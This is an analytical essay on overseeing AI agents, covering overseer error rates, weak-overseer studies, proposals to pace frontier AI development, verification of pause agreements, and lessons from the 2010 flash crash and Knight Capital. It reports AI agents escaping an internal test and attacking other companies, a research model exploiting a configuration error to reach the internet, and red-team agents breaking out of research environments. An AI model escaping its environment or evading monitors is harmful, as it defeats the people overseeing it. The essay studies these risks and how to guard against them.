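This happens easily. For example, suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and an AI overseer detects 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 99 of the harmful actions but also flags 9,999 harmless ones. At 5 minutes each, people need about 840 hours to review the 10,098 alarms. If the agents take all these actions in one day, keeping up requires about 105 people working eight-hour days.

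The overseer is right 99% of the time, but fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is real. Harmless actions so outnumber harmful ones that even a small error rate on them produces most of the alarms. The overseer is still very useful, because people would need more than 83,000 hours to review every action. Each harmful action it catches takes about 8.5 hours of human review, which is a short time to spend preventing an emptied bank account but a long time to spend preventing a misfiled letter.

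The operator can make the overseer less sensitive. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.1% and the detection rate to 90%, people need 91 hours to review about 1,090 alarms, but ten harmful actions get through instead of one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what those ten actions are, so the operator should use the three considerations from Partnership on AI to choose the setting. A single setting for all actions would be too strict for drafts or too lax for payments.

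### What a second overseer adds

A second overseer with the same error rates can reduce false alarms if people see only the actions that both overseers flag, or catch more harmful actions if people see every action that either one flags. The benefit depends on whether the overseers err independently. In the table, "half shared" means that when one overseer makes an error, the other makes the same error half the time.

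| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | Alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 99 | 10,098 | 842 |
| Both must flag, errors independent | 98 | 198 | 17 |
| Both must flag, errors half shared | 98.5 | 5,098 | 425 |
| Either may flag, errors independent | 99.99 | 19,998 | 1,667 |
| Either may flag, errors half shared | 99.5 | 15,098 | 1,258 |

If two overseers make independent errors, requiring both to flag an action cuts the work from 842 hours to 17 and lets through only about one more harmful action. The second overseer can also be slow and expensive, because it examines only the 10,098 actions the first one flagged. Shared errors reduce the benefit of a second overseer, and identical errors eliminate it. If the overseers share half their errors, requiring both to agree cuts the work only to 425 hours. If a flag from either overseer is enough, sharing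 half their errors raises the average number of missed harmful actions from 0.01 to 0.5.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so their errors cannot be assumed to be independent. The study of wrong test answers does not supply a figure for the table, because it measured how often two models agree when both are wrong. An operator would have to measure on its own tasks how often the second model is wrong when the first one is.

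Reid and colleagues recommend using different models but call this remedy limited. The agents in the AI Village came from more than one company, yet the claim that the invented contact list existed still spread among them. Language models also tend to drift towards the apparent consensus, so Reid and colleagues suggest hiding each model's first answer from the others, which makes an overseer less likely to repeat another model's verdict. A check that doesn't use a language model may be better still. A program that adds up payments may have faults, but it is unlikely to make the same mistake as a language model that misread an invoice.

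### When the overseer is weaker than the agent

An overseer as capable as the agents it checks may be too expensive to run on every action, and there may be no overseer as capable as the best agents. Tomašev and colleagues think weaker AI systems may be able to oversee stronger ones, but they want more research on whether this remains safe as the stronger systems approach AGI. The evidence from the two studies they cite is mixed.

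In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weaker language models judge arguments by stronger ones. The judges did better when two strong models argued for opposing answers than when a single model argued for an answer that might be right or wrong. They also did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters could read a text that the judges could not. On other tasks, debate did not consistently improve on the judges answering alone.

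In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the success of oversight declines as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system grows. They used four games between an overseer and a stronger system, and rated ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger side should win about ten games out of eleven. They also considered a chain in which each model oversees a somewhat stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that the chain would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, 14% in the social game Mafia, and 10% or less in both a war game and a search for flaws planted in code. The rates were lower for still stronger systems.

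The stronger side in each game was trying to win, so these percentages are not detection rates for ordinary work. An agent that makes honest mistakes should be easier to check. But a study cited by Reid and colleagues found that checks often fail even without opposition. In a chain of agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task, a flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In other experiments Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a group debate reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

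Supporters of built-in oversight can reply that much of it does not depend on the overseer's intelligence. A bank that refuses all transfers above $10,000 enforces that limit equally well against a simple agent and a brilliant one, as long as every transfer goes through the bank. Weak overseers are a serious problem mainly where someone has to judge an action's quality or purpose, which fixed limits cannot do.

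### New cases and people who see only summaries

Rules miss cases their authors did not foresee. One remedy is to forbid everything the rules do not expressly allow, so that unfamiliar actions go to a person for review. But if 2% of a million actions are unfamiliar, people have 20,000 cases to review, which takes 1,667 hours at 5 minutes each. That is about twice the work the AI overseer's alarms created.

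Limits on totals require less foresight. A company that caps an agent's spending at $50,000 a day caps its direct daily losses even from a fraud nobody imagined. This works only for harms that somebody measures, and some harms come entirely from permitted actions. Reid and colleagues mention a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms could not exchange messages, and each price change could look legitimate. A rule about individual prices would not have caught this, but a monitor of the whole market might have.

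Another objection is that people end up reviewing summaries instead of the actions themselves. In the calculation above, reviewers never see the other 990,000 actions, and in the 5 minutes they have for each alarm, they probably read an AI-written account of it. If that account leaves out the important fact, their approval means little. Ministers and company directors also depend on summaries, but they can question the staff who wrote them and hear from people who disagree.

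Reid and colleagues suggest ways to test whether reviewers still understand what they approve. An operator can insert known faults into the stream of cases and count how many the reviewers catch. It can also ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened in a finished piece of work, why it happened, and where they could have intervened. Tests with inserted faults have to be large. If reviewers catch all of 50 faults, their true miss rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 faults without a miss. The inserted faults also have to resemble real ones, so the difficulty with new cases applies here too. A standard form that states the task and the reasons makes the agents' own explanations easier to read, but Reid and colleagues warn that the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the action.

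Built-in oversight also needs someone to impose it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that safety checks add cost and delay, so safer agents may lose business to careless ones. They hope certified agents could charge higher prices, but admit that it is not always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task beforehand. A central operator could make the checks compulsory, but a company or group of agents that gained control of the operator could disable the safeguards or use them against others. Many of the measures also remain undeveloped. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if connecting new agents becomes almost effortless, the agent economy could grow faster than its safeguards.

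## The view that the pace itself must be limited

AI systems keep improving while their safeguards are being developed. Suppose a safety team needs a year to build and test reliable monitoring for each generation of AI agents, and can work on only one generation at a time. If a new generation appears every four months, the first runs for 12 months without reliable monitoring, the second for 20 and the third for 28. If a new generation appeared only once a year, each would run without reliable monitoring for 12 months. No generation would run without it if companies held each one back until its monitoring was ready.

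Supporters of a slower pace conclude that people have to slow AI down if they cannot speed up oversight. They could slow its use, for instance by making agents' deals final only after a day, which gives people more time to intervene. They could also slow its development, which leaves more time to build safeguards before anyone needs them. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But withholding a model from the public does not restrain the agents working inside the company that built it. The OpenAI agents that attacked other companies in July 2026 had escaped from an internal test.

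A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, as in the two-firm game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the same comparison to the leading AI companies. Most supporters of a limit therefore want companies and governments to act together.

### What supporters ask for

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the statement and said the world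 would need to slow AI's progress "at some point in the future". The blogger Zvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the groundwork has to come first, because companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate will be too late or will have to use much worse methods.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The second is the July attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar aims but greater abilities could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a personal forecast, and the July attack caused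 little economic damage.

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
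- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Amodei thought a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time for safety research. Postponing releases without doing that research would not improve their safeguards.

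At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, and wait before using a new model to help build its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) puts the possible waiting period at 60 to 90 days. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement.

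OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they want to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, though the limits could rise as safety methods improve. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. Unlike Amodei, OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, so better alignment alone would not justify unlimited progress.

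### How much time a waiting period buys

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The company may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

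A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 10% faster, the wait delays them by a little over a day, since 14 days of work with the old model would take 12.7 days with the new one. If the new model would double their speed, the delay is seven days. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. The comparison partly holds, because the delay is tiny when models contribute little to research and grows as they contribute more. But the delay can never exceed 14 days per model, however fast the new model is, so the wait may not keep progress from running away.

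In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly small. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe course is to stop the car. After reading about the 14 days, he decided that he should have written 85 instead of 50. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous abilities. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, or 42 if each new model doubles the speed of research. The proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, or half that with doubling. Even the law would therefore only just reach the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September, unless its other requirements slowed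 companies further.

Other critics want a permanent limit. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects both a pause and a ban as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. If the answer is no, the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is and has little to do with China.

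### The case against slowing down

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". If advanced AI gives its owner a lasting advantage, coming second is very damaging, and a government that cannot be sure what its rivals will do has a reason to keep going even if it shares Amodei's fears. Chinese commentators were also critical. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, while the two countries negotiate over safety. The controls extend the American lead, which makes it safer for American companies to slow down, but they also give China less reason to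 believe a slowdown is meant for its benefit.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. On this view, each company can judge when its own model is ready. The argument is weaker when the harm would fall on people outside the company, and a company that delays one model has no influence over what its rivals release in the meantime.

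If AI would save lives, delaying it also leads to deaths. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that AI would eventually save 5 million lives a year and that slowing development by a year postpones this benefit by a year. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than one in 1,600. Anyone who takes such a catastrophe seriously would consider that a small reduction. The delay may also cause fewer deaths than this, since new medicines have to go through trials and licensing however soon the model arrives. But the comparison assumes that a slower pace lowers the risk, which opponents dispute.

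They worry that only careful companies would slow down. The fastest developer sets the pace of the frontier, so if two of four equally advanced companies stop for a year and the other two carry on, the best model a year later will be about as capable as it would have been anyway, but it will belong to a company that was unwilling to stop. Amodei argues that rivals copy good safety practices more readily from a leader, so the careful companies may also have lost some influence.

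Others object to who is proposing the limit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race for market share produces the worst outcomes, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning that race and doubts that the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, worries instead about government. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him complaining that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would keep newcomers out. A regulator independent of the leading companies would address Karpf's objection, and a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would spare most newcomers, but neither would do much about a regulator that abused its power.

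### What happened when companies slowed alone

Anthropic's policy shows how competition can weaken a promise to stop. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a policy under which it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported at the time. In June it supported a pause only if several well-resourced companies near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work later that year without such an agreement.

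The slowdowns affected two stages of training. In pretraining, a model gains its general abilities from a very large amount of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success.

| Company and start | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
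| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Tests of whether agents could escape |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller internal research |

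OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the summer pause and some of its effects. Security work caused "great cost and delays" to research, and a significant number of tasks involving its new model, Astra, were still on hold in mid-August. New monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rival with the same hardware and no monitoring could therefore do about 20% more work. In a long race, that permanent advantage may matter more than two lost weeks.

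OpenAI paused model training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then set teams of agents to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them break out, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. This is the best evidence so far for Amodei's claim that companies could use extra time productively, but it doesn't show that 11 days were enough. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research later reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

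Both OpenAI pauses followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company, so it had a self-interested reason to stop. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence that a company will slow down voluntarily, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) points out that it had released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November. Customers would therefore not notice the difference for some time.

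Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November rather than wait. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a company leads its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead, compared with between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. On these figures, an American company that slows down has more to fear at first from American rivals than from Chinese ones. A binding rule would also be easiest to make for American companies, because they are under the same government.

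### Agreements between companies and between states

Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so the only penalty for ignoring it is embarrassment. It could still help if auditors' reports made careless companies easier to identify.

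Embedded evaluators could make such promises more credible. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to an employee's. Zvi disputes that the evaluators have received everything the companies promised, because companies have trade secrets to protect. Goodwill will not remove this difficulty, since an evaluator who sees enough to verify a slowdown also sees much that would be valuable to a rival.

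Amodei argues that only a law would bind every company. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of such a law, but Trump can veto it. A law would also settle the antitrust problem Critch raised about company boards, because companies would not need to negotiate a common rule among themselves.

The United States and China have made a smaller start. In September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. The channel may stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either builds, and neither government has accepted such a limit.

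### Why an agreement needs verification

A company or state that believes its rivals are cheating on a pause has a strong reason to cheat too. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* listed three requirements for a verifiable pause, none of which existed: a way for companies to confirm that their rivals have stopped, agreed thresholds for how fast is too fast, and a body with the standing to call a pause.

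How good the inspections have to be depends on the penalty. Suppose a company gains 1 unit by secretly breaking an agreement, inspectors catch it with probability d, and it then pays a penalty P. Cheating loses on average if

d × P > 1

If inspectors catch one cheat in five (d = 0.2), the penalty must exceed 5 units. At d = 0.5 it must exceed 2, and at d = 0.05 it must exceed 20. Repeated inspections lower the necessary penalty if the violation continues. Four independent inspections, each with a 20% chance of detecting it, together have a 59% chance of detecting it, so the penalty must exceed only about 1.7 units.

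Mistaken accusations push the penalty up again, because a company that expects punishment anyway gains less from being honest. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest company with probability f, the condition becomes

(d − f) × P > 1

With d = 0.2 and f = 0.05, the penalty must exceed about 6.7 units.

A court can impose a large fine on a company, but states have weaker options against each other. The simplest is to abandon the agreement and resume the race. If the cheat loses 2 units as a result, inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations to deter cheating. If the prize is large enough, deterrence may be impossible. A state that expects lasting dominance worth 100 units would need to fear a penalty of more than 500 at d = 0.2, and nobody could impose that penalty after it had won. Detection therefore has to come early enough for other states to respond, so the timing condition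 also applies when governments are the overseers.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues on similar grounds that governing AI is harder than controlling nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation, but only if the parties are patient, the dealings have no known end, and each party can see what the others do. An AI race fails the second condition if somebody might win outright, and the third if research is secret. Dasdan also cites the difficulty of separating civilian from military AI, low barriers to entry and the lack of substitutes. The working paper is preliminary, and its claim that verification is impossible seems too strong, because inspectors could observe some parts of AI development fairly well.

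### What inspectors could and could not see

Hardware is the easiest part of AI development to observe. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could require records of who buys them, although smugglers and front companies would evade some checks. A large data centre needs a lot of electricity and cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph the building and its power supply. With access to the site, inspectors could also look for a large training run, which uses many thousands of connected chips for weeks.

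This resembles arms control, which Anthropic suggested in June as a loose model. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Inspectors could count those missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. But nobody wants to destroy data centres, and one that is training a forbidden model looks much the same from outside as one that is answering customers' questions.

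As algorithms improve, hardware becomes a less reliable guide to what a developer can train. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it recently has, a model that needs 90,000 chips today will need 10,000 in two years for a training run of the same length. A treaty that covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips would then not apply to that run. The negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would bring more ordinary data centres under inspection.

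New ideas and small experiments leave hardly any trace. Anthropic continued its smaller research during its delay and expected this to recover part of the lost time. A waiting period is even harder to check from outside, since the same model on the same computers may be fixing a customer's software or improving the next model's training. Only someone who can read the company's internal records could tell the difference. Even then, people could dispute what the exemption for safety research covers, because a tool that finds errors in training code is useful both for that research and for improving the next model. American companies have begun to admit outsiders who might do this work. For an agreement with China, each government would have to let the other's inspectors, or people both of them trust, see how its best models are made.

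## What markets faster than people show about intervention

Supporters of a slower pace want to keep AI from getting ahead of the people who oversee it. In financial markets, trading has been faster than people for years. Programs place and withdraw orders within thousandths of a second, and exchanges and regulators have had to stop disruptions that no trader could follow as they happened. Most of these programs are far simpler than AI agents, but they belong to rival firms, react to one another and leave unusually detailed records.

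### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled traders that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-Minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

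The company left the sale to a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

The 9% rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts. They soon began selling them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute is 900. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 50,000, the target rises to 4,500, even though no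 new buyer has appeared. In 14 seconds at the worst point, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts to sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading |
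| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares collapse and recover |
| 2:51 | The program finishes its sale |
| After the close | Stock exchanges agree to cancel more than 20,000 trades |

The pause at 2:45:28 was a circuit breaker. Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, told the US Senate that the price had dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second just before the pause. A person needs about a second to notice and react, so nobody could have pressed a button in time to interrupt that drop. During the five-second pause, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers came forward.

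The circuit breaker worked even though it did not stop the fund company's program, which sold roughly 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the pause, while prices were rising. It also did not require anyone to understand the cause. People had less than five minutes from the start of the steep fall at 2:41 to work out what was wrong, and the regulators published their explanation almost five months later. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, describes the SEC's side of that inquiry, which needed three months just to collect comparable data from the stock exchanges.

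The usual warning signs were also misleading. According to Berman, the number of orders close to the current E-Mini price stayed stable for most of the day, and the gap between buying and selling prices remained narrow even as prices fell. Only the full list of orders showed that buyers were disappearing. Buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. A trader who watched only the orders near the current price would have thought the market healthy until very late.

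People still disagree about how much blame the large sale deserves. CME Group (2010) pointed out that it made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in E-Minis, though an exchange has an interest in defending its own market. Berman argues that the sale mattered because it changed how other traders behaved. In a survey that June, over 80% of American retail advisers blamed an overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. But *The Flash Crash*, a study based on records of individual trades, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the previous three days. An inspector who examined any one of these firms that afternoon might therefore have found it behaving normally. *A new sociology of humans and machines* argues more generally that nobody can deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone.

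### When each firm stops by itself

Problems in individual shares worsened just as the futures began to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had their own circuit breakers, which paused their trading programs when prices moved too far. People then took over, as the designers had intended, and had to decide whether to resume trading.

Traders told Berman and his colleagues that they could not tell whether prices were really moving so fast or whether their data were faulty. They could not trade on faulty data, and they did not necessarily want to trade if the prices were real. Many firms withdrew altogether, while some switched to manual trading but could follow only a few shares because trading volume had risen nearly tenfold.

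Each withdrawal was prudent, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers. The only remaining offers were often "stub quotes", absurd prices that firms post to meet a formal duty to quote and don't expect anyone to accept. So customers who had told their brokers to sell at the best available price sold some shares for a penny. Berman compares the firms to spectators in a stadium, who can all see if everybody sits or everybody stands, but not if half sit and half stand. He adds that Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the country, was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next because nobody was willing to buy another $25 million of its shares. The price then rose by more than a quarter in five minutes.

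The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares under its own rules. CME Group reports that orders for three of them went to other trading venues, where the prices kept falling. More than two minutes after E-Mini trading had resumed, shares in one of the three, the consulting firm Accenture, sold for one cent. The traders Berman's team interviewed did not think the slowdowns had stopped them from trading, so the slowdowns may not have caused the collapse. But they failed to prevent it, because a rule that binds one venue does not stop another from accepting the order.

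That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from its earlier level. SEC testimony soon afterwards put the number of affected securities at 286, and the regulators' final report put it at more than 300. An investor who had sold 100 shares of a $40 stock at $15 got them back, but one who had sold at $17 lost $2,300 because that price was only 57.5% lower. The power to cancel trades gave people hours rather than seconds to intervene, but only for the most extreme losses.

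### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million because its staff could not stop their own system quickly enough. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller orders for the exchanges. A technician copied Knight's new code for the router to seven of its eight servers but missed the last one.

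The eighth server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting the old code. The new software then reused the old code's activation signal, so orders that switched on the new feature on seven servers switched on the defective old code on the eighth. The old code kept sending orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

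The first sign of the fault came at 8:01 a.m., when Knight's systems began sending staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the old code. Knight had 89 minutes to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 and it could do any harm. But the company had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account also held other trades. The monitoring screen fell behind because of the high volume, and it did not show the limit for each account. Knight's technicians then tried to fix the problem while the system kept trading. Acting early on a wrong diagnosis, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the defective code there too and made the problem worse. In terms of the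 timing condition, staff detected the problem reasonably fast once trading began but understood it too late.

An automatic limit would not have required anyone to diagnose the fault. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop an order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, a combined average of roughly $148 million a minute. At that rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison would not have required understanding the old code.

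In the Knight case, unlike the 2010 crash, one company had full authority over the faulty system and could have disconnected it at any moment, but it had no rule for when to do so. The exchanges had less reason to intervene because each of Knight's orders was valid by itself. They later cancelled trades in only a handful of the stocks, and competitors who had traded with Knight kept their profits.

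Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A second technician's check of the eight servers might have prevented the later loss at almost no cost.

### Thousands of crashes too short to notice

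Share prices sometimes jump or plunge in less time than a person needs to notice. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched for such events in American share prices from 2006 to 2011. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. Spikes met the same criteria in the opposite direction. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, more than ten per trading day across all the stocks.

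Johnson and colleagues then examined the distribution of event sizes. Events longer than a second fitted a power law, a pattern in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. Prices often follow this pattern over longer periods too. When the researchers included shorter events, the fit broke down at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate, so the researchers suggest that below this limit machines alone determine prices. *Brave new world*, a related paper for the British government, puts the change at roughly 600 to 800 milliseconds.

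They also modeled why machines alone might produce more crashes. Each trader in the model chooses a strategy based on the last m price movements, each either up or down, and there are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. Fast programs have time to consider only a little information, so m is small. With m = 3 there are 16 strategies. If there are 8 traders, few will use the same strategy, but if there are 160, an average of ten will use each one. In *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson describes the resulting groups as "cyber mobs" that attack part of the market together without planning to.

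Crowding makes price movements larger because trades within the same group no longer cancel out. If N traders buy and sell independently, the typical fluctuation grows in proportion to √N, so 100 times as many traders produce fluctuations 10 times as large. In the crowded phase of the model, fluctuations grow in proportion to N, so the same increase in traders makes them 100 times as large. One proposed remedy is to add traders with different strategies. The case for using different AI models to check one another is similar.

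The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence that the events occurred. The data did not identify who made each trade, so Johnson and colleagues could not observe people dropping out below 650 milliseconds. They inferred it from the match with human reaction times, and they acknowledged that other explanations might fit. They also suggested that these tiny "fractures" might be related to the financial crisis, because the ten stocks with the most events were all financial institutions. The turmoil of those years may just have caused both. The published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), keeps the central claim of a sudden change to an "all-machine phase".

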